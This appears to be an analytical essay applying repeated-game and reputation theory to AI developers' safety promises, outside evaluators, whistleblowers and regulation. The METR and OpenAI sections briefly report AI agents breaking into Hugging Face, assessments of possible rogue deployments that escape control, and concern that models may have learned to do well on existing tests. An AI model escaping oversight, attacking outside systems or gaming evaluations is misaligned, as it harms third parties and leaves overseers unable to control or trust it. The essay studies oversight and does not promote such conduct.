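In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied cartels in which each firm knows its own price and sales but not its rivals'. The firms report their own sales to each other, and those that sold too much compensate those that sold too little, as in the lysine cartel. Harrington and Skrzypacz found that this also fits how the citric acid and vitamin cartels operated.

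A firm could save money by understating its sales, but in the model's equilibrium a lower reported total makes the cartel more likely to collapse, and that added risk costs the firm more than it would save. Firms therefore report honestly even though no one else sees their true sales.

Developers have a reason not to report safety incidents, because reporting one loses them trust and reporting none makes them look careful. Self-reports would work better if suspiciously clean records also had consequences, such as an outside inspection of any developer that runs many dangerous tests and reports no incidents.

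### Acting without knowing what others saw

Private signals are sometimes nearly the same for everyone. Suppose the hospitals see nine out of ten of the bad news stories the banks see. If the banks stay after a bad story, their expected payoff is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7, so they leave, and the threat works again.

George Mailath and Stephen Morris found in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (2002) that small disagreements of this kind can still make a rule of permanent punishment break down. If the banks abandoned a developer years ago over a story that the hospitals missed, later events may never reveal the misunderstanding. Strategies that depend only on recent events remain equilibria, provided that players strictly prefer to follow them under public monitoring. Any disagreement over a two-quarter suspension ends when the suspension does, which is another reason to prefer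 short suspensions to permanent ones.

In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki instead constructed equilibria in which each player randomizes its actions so that the other does equally well by cooperating or cheating, whatever either has seen. Neither player then has to guess the other's signals. The approach works best when the signals are almost perfectly accurate. Its weakness is that indifferent players have no particular reason to choose the probabilities the equilibrium requires.

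Customers can avoid the guessing more simply with a standing rule. A hospital group could write into its contract that a failed test suspends purchases for a fixed time, whatever the banks do. Suppose the developer can afford its precautions while one group has suspended purchases, and each group's suspension costs it 0.625 periods of total business. A breach raises the chance of each suspension by 0.4, so its expected cost across the two groups is 0.5, which equals the breach gain g. An honest developer loses 0.125 per period on average, so v is 0.875, the same as with one public signal.

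The rule works only if customers are large enough to impose a sufficient loss on the developer. A customer that provides 5 per cent of the developer's business and acts alone would have to impose a loss of 1.25 periods, but at δ = 0.95 even leaving for good would cost the developer only 0.95 periods. A government may be large enough, since it can restrict a whole market as well as stop buying.

The most general result is in Takuo Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022), which proves that the folk theorem holds for almost all kinds of private monitoring if each player can receive enough different signals, even when the players never talk. They convey what they have seen through their actions, over long stretches of play. Cooperation is therefore possible in principle when information is private, but this method requires a great deal of patience and an elaborate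 shared code. AI developers' customers, staff and governments have neither, so talking is a much easier solution for them.

### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, most outside testers of AI models saw little beyond the model. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testers often got only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face. Nor do they cover the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all internal use.

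In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei promised to give a team such as METR continuing, employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to that of supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR's access had begun. Six METR staff members use the company's workspace, equipment and internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

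Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to read the evidence and publish "reasoned conclusions". In the model's terms, METR turns a private signal into a public one. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can still require redactions.

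An assessment published three weeks later illustrates these terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

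Readers can see little of the basis for that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR (2025) had earlier compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance.

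The access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's public Risk Report for August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but someone who read only that sentence would have been less uncertain than Anthropic was.

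### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four outside groups. They will examine model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, within limits agreed in advance. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

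| Assessor | What it examines | Terms that affect what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a test of the company's monitors to follow | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
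| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, a non-profit lab, also writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

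The ban on publishing results about internal-only models applies to the models that outsiders can observe least. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so under these terms Transluce could not have published its findings about that model. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This helps if the committee is willing to act alone, but customers and governments would not know there was anything to react to.

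According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

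### What the power to withhold does to a signal

Such rights can be more valuable than they seem. Suppose the probability of a bad assessment from an evaluator takes the usual illustrative values, 0.1 after a kept promise and 0.5 after a broken one. If the evaluator always publishes, v is 0.875. If each bad assessment instead has a 50% chance of staying secret, the likelihood ratio is still 5 and v does not change. But the developer must be more patient, with a δ of at least 0.74 instead of 0.59, because a breach is less likely to have consequences.

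A developer won't choose at random which assessments to withhold. Suppose 10% of a careful developer's assessments are bad and it releases half of those, while 50% of a careless developer's assessments are bad and it releases one in ten of those. Outsiders then see a bad assessment with probability 0.05 in either case, so bad assessments give them no information about which kind of developer they are observing.

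An evaluator can fix this by announcing every time the developer blocks an assessment. If the audience treats a blocked assessment as a bad one, the probability of a bad or blocked assessment returns to 0.1 for a careful developer and 0.5 for a careless one. But developers also have honest reasons for secrecy. If they block 30 per cent of good assessments to protect trade secrets, these probabilities rise to 0.37 and 0.65, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.8 and v falls to 0.34.

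A reader who learns that Anthropic redacted most of the informative evidence can't conclude much from that, because a careful company in a race would probably do the same. METR could still publish its verdict, so the reader loses less than if Anthropic had blocked the whole assessment, but has to trust METR's judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this asks too much of evaluators. No one has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on opaque judgement, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor of company accounts can publish a one-line opinion because the profession agrees on what that line means.

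Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which a developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators publicly report whether the evidence supports them. A claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is narrow enough that a short verdict is informative even if much of the evidence stays confidential.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

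METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed how AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how its staff used and monitored AI and about the pace of progress. METR also ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential facts could appear in the public report.

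METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made one that was very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially in the following months, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

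The assessment covered companies at a fixed time, whether or not they were releasing anything. METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that this breadth let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The companies received a draft of the industry-wide report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR calls the lack of approval rights an improvement on earlier arrangements.

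METR acknowledges weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It explains that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

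Silent exit is the most serious of these. Readers know that four companies finished, but under the terms METR could not tell them whether another had started and left. By the arithmetic above, a company's power to suppress a result does most damage when nobody learns the company has used it. METR also avoided comparing companies, although customers would need comparisons to move their business from a careless developer to a careful one. METR probably needed some such concessions to get four rival companies into a first pilot, and it wants clearer disclosure standards for later assessments.

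### Whether evaluators can afford to speak

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify auditors with such ties. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervision makes the arrangement look stronger than it is.

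METR is funded by donations, publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, and takes no payment from Anthropic for the work, though it accepts free use of the models. This removes the most obvious reason to soften a finding, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access, which is a concern under Compte's and Kandori and Matsushima's results. In November, while working inside the company, METR told the public that Anthropic might have crossed an early warning threshold and that its public figure was less informative than it could have been. Neither statement accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, which would be a harder test of METR's independence.

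Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that copy successful strategies. An auditor can invest in good tools, at a cost of 1 per company, or do no real checking, at no cost. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safe to be, but the government cannot directly tell the two kinds apart.

Paying auditors for every unsafe company they catch fails when companies learn to behave safely in front of good auditors, because those auditors then catch nobody, earn nothing and lose their investment. Bova and colleagues call these payments "Adversarial Incentives". They recommend "Vigilant Incentives" instead, under which the government pays every auditor except those it finds to have missed unsafe behaviour.

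In a simplified calculation, suppose an auditor is paid R, good auditing costs 1, and the government discovers a poor auditor's failure with probability h. A good auditor earns R − 1 and a poor one earns R(1 − h), so good auditing is more profitable only when Rh is greater than 1. If R is 2, the government must discover more than half the failures. This agrees with the paper's warning that governments still need strong monitoring of their own. Bova and colleagues also found that auditing can slow companies down unnecessarily when the risks are low, though private auditors balanced this danger against unsafe development better than direct regulation did.

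The model leaves out some features of the present arrangements. In the model, the government forces every company to accept an auditor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose theirs. The model also has no redactions, and a good auditor that finds a breach always acts on it.

### Governments

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test models that other outsiders cannot. Anthropic gave both continuing access to its systems and values their national security expertise. Their findings go first to the developer, which can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. Some findings should never become public, since a description of how to defeat a safeguard against biological weapons would help an attacker.

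Both bodies depend on developers' invitations, so they could lose access by embarrassing a company. The UK institute still published an account in August of an incident in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had misbehaved, and it included its own mistakes. Unlike METR, these bodies belong to governments, which can regulate developers or stop buying from them. A minister can act on a private test result before customers learn of it, if the result is reliable enough to justify the action in public later.

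California's Office of Emergency Services sees mostly what developers write in their confidential reports, and it publishes only anonymised totals. SB 53 allows it to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. The office has no commercial relationship to protect, so it has little to lose by speaking, but the law restricts what it may say. The state can respond privately to the reports, but customers can hardly respond to them at all.

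### Employees who leave

Employees see more than any evaluator. They also have the most to lose by speaking, because their salary, shares, colleagues and next job may all depend on the company. This risk makes them more believable when they do speak. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains that a signal is credible when people about whom it is false would lose too much by sending it. A safety researcher who thinks the company is dangerous loses less by resigning in protest than one who thinks it is careful, because the job has already become hard to bear.

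When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After Kelsey Piper described the agreements in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), OpenAI released former employees from them. Staff now risk less money by criticising the company, so more of them will speak, but each one's criticism will be slightly weaker evidence.

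Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, speaking for himself and not the company, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk. His view suggests that people inside Anthropic disagree less about the danger than about whether to stay.

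By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's job put him in an unusually good position to see any gap between OpenAI's safety work and its published account of that work. But neither a complaint about culture nor a warning about extinction identifies a broken promise. Jan Leike's remark in 2024 that the Superalignment team struggled to get computing power was more useful for checking a particular pledge.

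Suppose that a senior safety employee resigns in public protest in one year out of ten at a careful developer and in three out of ten at a careless one. An audience that initially saw a 10 per cent chance that a developer was careless would raise its estimate to 25 per cent after a resignation. A second resignation for independent reasons would raise it to 50 per cent, but one prompted by the first would add much less. Resignations have the advantage of being public, so customers and officials know that others have seen them too. The drawback is that a person who has left can no longer see what happens inside the developer.

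### Protection for those who stay

California's SB 53 lets some employees of frontier model developers report without resigning. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting, or use contracts to stop them from reporting, a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Because the act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, these protections should cover reports of many broken safety promises. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

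The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test has to rely on more general laws, such as California's protection for workers who report violations of law to a government agency. Embedded evaluators are not employees of the developer, so they probably fall outside the act.

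SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper, so its main effect is to pass employees' private signals to a government. The Attorney General can use those signals to investigate and sue, but customers and recruits learn nothing until then. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader. It also protects contractors, and people who go public if the authorities failed to act on their report or the danger to the public is imminent.

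## Reputation when conduct is only partly visible

People use "reputation" for two different mechanisms. One is punishment by agreement, the threat to withdraw trust after a bad signal. The other is learning, in which the audience uses a company's record to find out what kind of company it is. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, separates them because punishment by agreement is just one equilibrium among many, whereas uncertainty about what kind of player one faces can rule some equilibria out.

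Suppose a developer is either committed or opportunistic. A committed developer always keeps its safety promises, perhaps because its leaders believe in them or because its charter requires it. An opportunistic developer keeps them only when doing so benefits it. After an incident, an audience that has agreed to punish incidents leaves even though it doesn't suspect a breach. An audience that is still learning which kind of developer it faces leaves because it now thinks the developer is less likely to be committed.

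### Passing for a company that keeps its word

An opportunistic developer can profit from this uncertainty by behaving as a committed one would. Suppose everyone sees its conduct, and the audience expects an opportunistic developer to break its promise for the first time in period 8, so it withholds trust in that period. A developer that keeps its promise anyway earns nothing in period 8, but the audience concludes that it is committed and trusts it from then on. The developer therefore loses at most one period of business by imitating a committed one. In the running example, with its illustrative payoffs, its average value is at least δ, or 0.9 when δ = 0.9. Permanent distrust is always an equilibrium when the audience knows that the developer is opportunistic, but it is not an equilibrium under this uncertainty.

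Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended this to noisy signals. If a patient developer earns much less in some equilibrium than a committed one would if the audience recognised it, the audience must expect opportunistic developers to behave differently from committed ones. A developer that always keeps its promise will then produce a record that looks more and more like a committed developer's, and the audience will eventually trust it. If the developer is patient enough, the time this takes hardly matters, so it can earn nearly 1 in every equilibrium, compared with at most 0.875 under punishment by agreement when p = 0.1 and q = 0.5.

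The result requires the audience to think that the developer might be committed, though the chance can be tiny. It also requires that p and q differ, and that the audience can keep watching a developer it does not trust. Finally, it assumes that the audience decides one period at a time. Most customers do, but governments and rivals plan further ahead. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) study an opponent that looks ahead but is less patient than the player building the reputation. Against such an opponent, it can help to be known for carrying out threats as well as for keeping promises.

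A developer can earn more with a reputation for occasional breaches than with a spotless one. In the earlier example of the banks and hospitals, customers gain 1 from a careful developer and lose 2 from a careless one, so they stay as long as they think the chance of a breach is below one third. A developer known to break its promise in just under a third of all periods would keep its customers and earn about 1.17 per period, compared with 1 if it always kept its promise.

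### How fast a record convinces

Suppose the audience initially believes there is a 0.3 chance that a developer is committed, and expects an opportunistic one to break its promise in every period. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a clean period is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the developer is committed. Five clean periods multiply the odds by about 19, from 3:7 to about 8:1, which raises the belief to 0.89. One incident then divides the odds by 5 and cuts the belief to 0.62. That is below the two thirds these customers need, so they leave, but they return after one more clean period.

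The next table does the same calculation for the rough, illustrative values of p and q given earlier for different signals.

| Bad signal | p | q | Belief after five clean periods | Belief after one bad signal follows | Clean periods in a row to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report on launch day | 0.02 | 0.90 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 2 |
| Running example | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 6 |
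| Public accusation by an expert | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 10 |
| Publicly reported incident | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 13 |
| Leak or whistleblower's complaint | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 74 |
| None, as with unseen internal use | p = q | p = q | 0.30 | 0.30 | never |

If each period is a quarter, a developer would need more than 18 years without a leak to convince this audience that it protects its model weights. Internal use that leaves no trace outside the company never changes the audience's belief, so how well the developer behaves there has no effect on its reputation.

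An opportunistic developer may also keep its promises for a while, in which case the audience learns even less from a clean record than the table suggests. Committed and opportunistic developers behave alike when keeping a promise requires little sacrifice, so the audience learns most when it requires a large one. Anthropic faced such a situation when it disclosed incidents that the victims had not noticed. If a committed developer would disclose in that position 80 per cent of the time and an opportunistic one 20 per cent, that single disclosure would raise the audience's belief that the developer is committed from 0.3 to 0.63, a larger increase than five quarters without a reported incident would produce.

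Anthropic's open decision in February 2026 to drop the pause commitment from its scaling policy is harder to interpret. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) studies a patient player that announces what it will do and then may or may not do it. Such a player can earn the full value of commitment if the audience sees signals of whether it kept its word and is slightly unsure which actions are open to the player in each period. Anthropic's change is compatible with a reputation for following its current policy, but it weakens any reputation for pausing, which is what people who relied on the earlier version cared about.

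### What few observations do to the guarantee

Fudenberg and Levine's result describes very patient players, so it matters how patient they have to be. The audience can be wrong about a developer only so many times. Each time it withholds trust from a developer that is in fact keeping its promise, the signals in that period tend to push its belief up. Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, use a standard bound of this kind. A sharper version for the running example gives

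N ≤ ln(1/μ)/D, where D = p·ln(p/r) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−r)).

N is the average number of periods in which the audience withholds trust from a developer that always keeps its promise, μ is the probability the audience initially assigns to the developer being committed, and r is the chance of a bad signal that the audience expects when it is just willing to trust. If customers accept up to a one-third chance of a breach, r is 0.1 + 0.4/3, or about 0.23. D is then 0.06 and, with μ = 0.3, N is at most 20 periods.

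In the worst case, all 20 periods come at the start, which leaves the developer an average value of 0.82 at δ = 0.99 and 0.36 at δ = 0.95. The limit is 45 periods for reported incidents and about 375 for leaks, or 94 years if each period is a quarter. When q = 0.14, no threat could enforce the promise. A patient enough developer could still build a reputation, but it might have to wait about 1,300 periods, so the guarantee can be largely theoretical.

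These are worst cases across all equilibria, and a real audience may well trust a new company before it has a record. But frontier developers have made safety promises only since 2023 and release a few major models a year, so for most promises the record is too short to build the reputation that the theorem describes.

### Why reputations fade

Also, once a long record has made the audience nearly certain that a developer is committed, a single bad signal hardly changes its belief. An incident lowers a belief of 0.89 to 0.62, but lowers 0.99 only to 0.95 and 0.999 only to 0.995. An opportunistic developer with an excellent reputation can therefore occasionally break its promise with almost no penalty.

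Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that imperfect monitoring eventually destroys the reputation. If an opportunistic developer never cheated, the audience would learn nothing from the signals and would have no reason to react to them, so the developer would have no reason to behave. It must therefore cheat sometimes, and over enough periods the extra bad signals reveal that it is opportunistic. Under perfect monitoring, a reputation can last forever because the first breach would expose the developer.

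The proof assumes that every signal can occur after any conduct, that conduct affects the odds of the signals, and that breaking the promise brings a gain in a single round. The running example meets all three assumptions. The result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's, because they calculate a patient player's value from the start of the game, while Cripps and colleagues hold patience fixed and ask what happens much later. A patient developer can benefit from its reputation for a long time before losing it.

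An AI developer's reputation may fade too slowly for the fading to matter. Suppose the audience believes with probability 0.99 that a developer is committed, but the developer is opportunistic and breaks its promise in one period out of five. The audience knows that opportunistic developers behave like this. The developer's rate of bad signals is 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a committed developer. The audience's belief then takes roughly 150 periods to fall to one half, which is nearly 40 years if each period is a quarter. The developer would break its promise about 30 times in those years.

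Changes of leadership matter sooner. A company's commitment depends on the people who run it, so a record made under one chief executive is weaker evidence about the next. Suppose in each period there is a 5 per cent chance that new leaders take over, with the original 0.3 chance of being committed, and outsiders can't tell when this has happened. The belief can then never rise above 0.92, however long the developer goes without an incident. If the chance of new leaders is 25 per cent, the ceiling is 0.66 and these customers never trust the developer.

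Some turnover helps sustain reputations, however. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need something that keeps renewing the audience's uncertainty, such as a player whose character can change. At a belief of 0.92, an incident still hurts the developer a good deal, so it has a reason to take care. Competition can have a similar effect. In Hörner's *Reputation and Competition*, disappointed customers leave for rival firms, and this threat keeps good firms working hard even after long success. These departures also drive some good firms out of business, since their products sometimes disappoint through bad luck.

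Outsiders can see some changes in personnel. The departures of Jan Leike in 2024 and David Robinson in 2026 gave them reason to discount part of OpenAI's earlier record, especially the promises those two handled.

### When looking careful leads to bad decisions

In the cases so far, a concern for reputation has improved conduct, or at least done no harm. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives an example in which it makes everyone worse off. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains the problem with a mechanic who knows whether a car needs a new engine or a tune-up. Motorists see which repairs the mechanic has made, but not what the cars needed. They suspect that some mechanics replace every engine.

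The same can happen to a developer whose releases are public but whose test results are not. Suppose half of all models have bad test results. A careful developer delays those models and releases the rest, while a reckless one releases everything. Customers gain 1 when the developer's decision fits the test results and lose 2 when it doesn't, so they leave once they think the developer is more than two-thirds likely to be reckless.

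1. Customers start with a 10 per cent suspicion. Each release doubles the odds that the developer is reckless, so the suspicion is 64 per cent after four releases in a row and 78 per cent after five.
2. A careful developer that has released four models in a row would lose its customers by releasing a fifth. It is tempted to delay the next model even if the tests are clean.
3. Customers foresee this. A developer that delays whatever the tests show is no use to them, so they leave after four releases.
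4. The developer is now in the same position after three releases, and the reasoning runs back to the beginning.

A patient developer in this situation earns almost nothing, although it would have made the right decision every time if nobody had suspected it.

According to Ely and colleagues, this loss occurs when customers can choose not to take part, their absence hides what the company does next, and even good decisions can look bad. It persists even if customers later learn something about the consequences, unless that information is perfectly accurate. It disappears if customers think the company is likely enough to be committed to good decisions. Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss when they all have long-run aims.

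Most releases of AI models don't meet the second condition, because a customer who has left can still read about the next launch. Private dealings fit better, since a hospital that stops piloting a developer's unreleased models no longer hears how the developer handles bad results. A milder version of the temptation probably affects dangerous tests. A careful developer that fears losing the audience's trust after one more incident may cancel a useful hacking test, which would make the public less safe.

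### Release, delay and hidden test results

Even if customers keep watching, they can learn only how often a developer delays its models, not whether it delays the right ones. A developer that delays a random half of its models has the same public record as one that delays only the half with bad results. Luo and Wolitzky ask when a reputation for acting at the right frequency is enough.

The answer depends on which models an opportunistic developer would rather delay. Suppose it has delayed a model with clean results and released one with bad results. If it had done the reverse, outsiders would have seen the same number of delays, so its reputation would have been the same. If the reverse also earns more, an opportunistic developer that wants a certain record of delays will delay the dangerous models, and the audience can trust the record. In mathematical terms, the requirement is

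u(release, clean) + u(delay, bad) > u(release, bad) + u(delay, clean),

where u is the developer's payoff. Luo and Wolitzky call this strict supermodularity, and it must hold whether or not the audience trusts the developer.

AI developers may not meet this condition, because the models with the worst test results are often the most capable and so the most valuable. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for releasing a clean model, 0 for any delay, and 1.5 − d for releasing a model with bad results, where d is the developer's expected loss from the lawsuits, accidents and reduced trust that the release itself causes. The condition holds when d is above 0.5. If d is lower, an opportunistic developer will delay its safe, less capable models and release the dangerous ones. An audience that thinks committed developers are rare will then put no trust in a record of delays, however long it is.

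At d = 0.6, releasing the dangerous model still earns 0.9, far more than delaying it. The penalty only has to make a dangerous release less profitable than a safe one, not unprofitable, because the developer's wish to keep up its record of delays is then enough to make it delay. This is a better argument for modest liability than the usual one about deterrence.

A similar argument applies to published risk ratings, which outsiders can't check against the underlying tests. Luo and Wolitzky show that even a small penalty for lying can let a patient sender build a reputation for a particular way of reporting, which need not be fully honest. In their example, a prosecutor gains from every conviction, and the prosecutor's best policy is to make reports just informative enough for judges to keep convicting.

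These results require the audience to know how often test results are bad and to see each delay. Usually it can do neither. Developers rarely announce release dates far enough ahead for anyone to notice a delay, and a delay may have nothing to do with safety. The audience must also believe that companies that delay at random are rare compared with companies that delay for good reasons.

### An audience that doubts its own monitoring

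The calculations above assume that the audience knows p and q, but nobody outside the AI companies does. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) shows that this uncertainty can prevent a reputation from forming. Its example is a firm that earns an environmental label when buyers don't know whether the label is genuine or worthless.

Suppose the audience thinks it equally likely that incident reporting is thorough or patchy. If it is thorough, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, as before. If it is patchy, only one incident in five reaches the public, so p = 0.02 and q = 0.1. A careful developer under thorough reporting and a careless one under patchy reporting both have a bad signal in 10 per cent of periods, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Five clean periods raise the belief that the developer is committed from 0.3 to only 0.51, compared with 0.89 if reporting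 is known to be thorough. If bad signals then appear in one period in ten, the belief drifts back to 0.3 and stays there.

Deb and Ishii construct equilibria in which an audience unsure how reports relate to conduct never trusts the developer, however patient the developer is, so an opportunistic developer never behaves safely. A careless developer with patchy reporting benefits from this uncertainty, because the audience would otherwise discover its carelessness.

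*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows that an audience's slightly mistaken beliefs can also undo a reputation. Suppose the audience believes that a committed developer would have incidents in 9 per cent of periods, when the best anyone can achieve is 10 per cent. Over a long enough record, it will decide that an opportunistic developer having a good run explains the evidence better than commitment does. A very patient developer then earns no more than the 0.875 available from punishment by agreement. With rates this close, however, the odds against commitment grow by a factor of 2.7 only about every 1,700 periods, so an error this small hardly matters for AI developers. A large error does matter, because people who think that a really careful company would never have an incident will conclude from the first one that the developer was never committed.

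In Deb and Ishii's model, the developer solves this problem by taking actions that reveal how good the monitoring is, as well as actions that keep its promise. A developer could let outside assessors plant known failures in its logs and publish how many its monitors caught. If the assessors found that the monitors caught nearly all of the failures and that the company reported them, they could rule out the patchy case. A clean record would then count as much as it does in the table.

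A company that suppresses bad news can make such evidence less reliable. In Hauser's *Censorship and reputation*, a firm can pay to censor what its customers see, and some equilibria sustain high quality once censorship is expensive enough. Evaluators raise the cost of censorship when they announce every finding that a company blocks.

Deb and Ishii also find that one initial demonstration is not generally enough. The audience has to think the developer may be a type that keeps repeating such demonstrations, though they can become less frequent over time. Developers replace their models, their monitoring tools and the people who read the alerts, so a successful drill in 2026 would be weak evidence of how well the monitoring works in 2028.

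## Choosing promises whose breaches are hard to detect

Developers write their own safety promises, so they decide how easily outsiders could catch them breaking one. A developer that expects its audience to mistake bad luck for carelessness has a reason to prefer promises that seldom produce bad signals, even if it intends to keep them.

### What a developer gains by being hard to check

With the running example's illustrative numbers (p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and g = 0.5), losing 1.25 periods of business after each bad signal is just enough to deter a breach. If a developer faces this loss whatever it promised, it earns 1 − 1.25p per period on average by keeping its promise and 1.5 − 1.25q by always breaking it.

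| Promise | p | q | Cost of a bad signal | Payoff if kept | Payoff if always broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check it | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Only insiders can check it | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.25 | 0.975 | 1.425 |
| Loosely worded | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

Outsiders see the same events under the loosely worded promise as under the checkable one, but only 40 per cent of the audience considers them a breach. The rest keep buying, so the developer loses 0.5 periods after a bad signal.

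A committed developer earns 0.1 more per period by promising something only insiders can check, because it faces fewer false alarms. An opportunistic developer earns 0.55 more, because it can break the promise and rarely get caught. Since both types of developer prefer such promises, choosing one doesn't prove bad faith.

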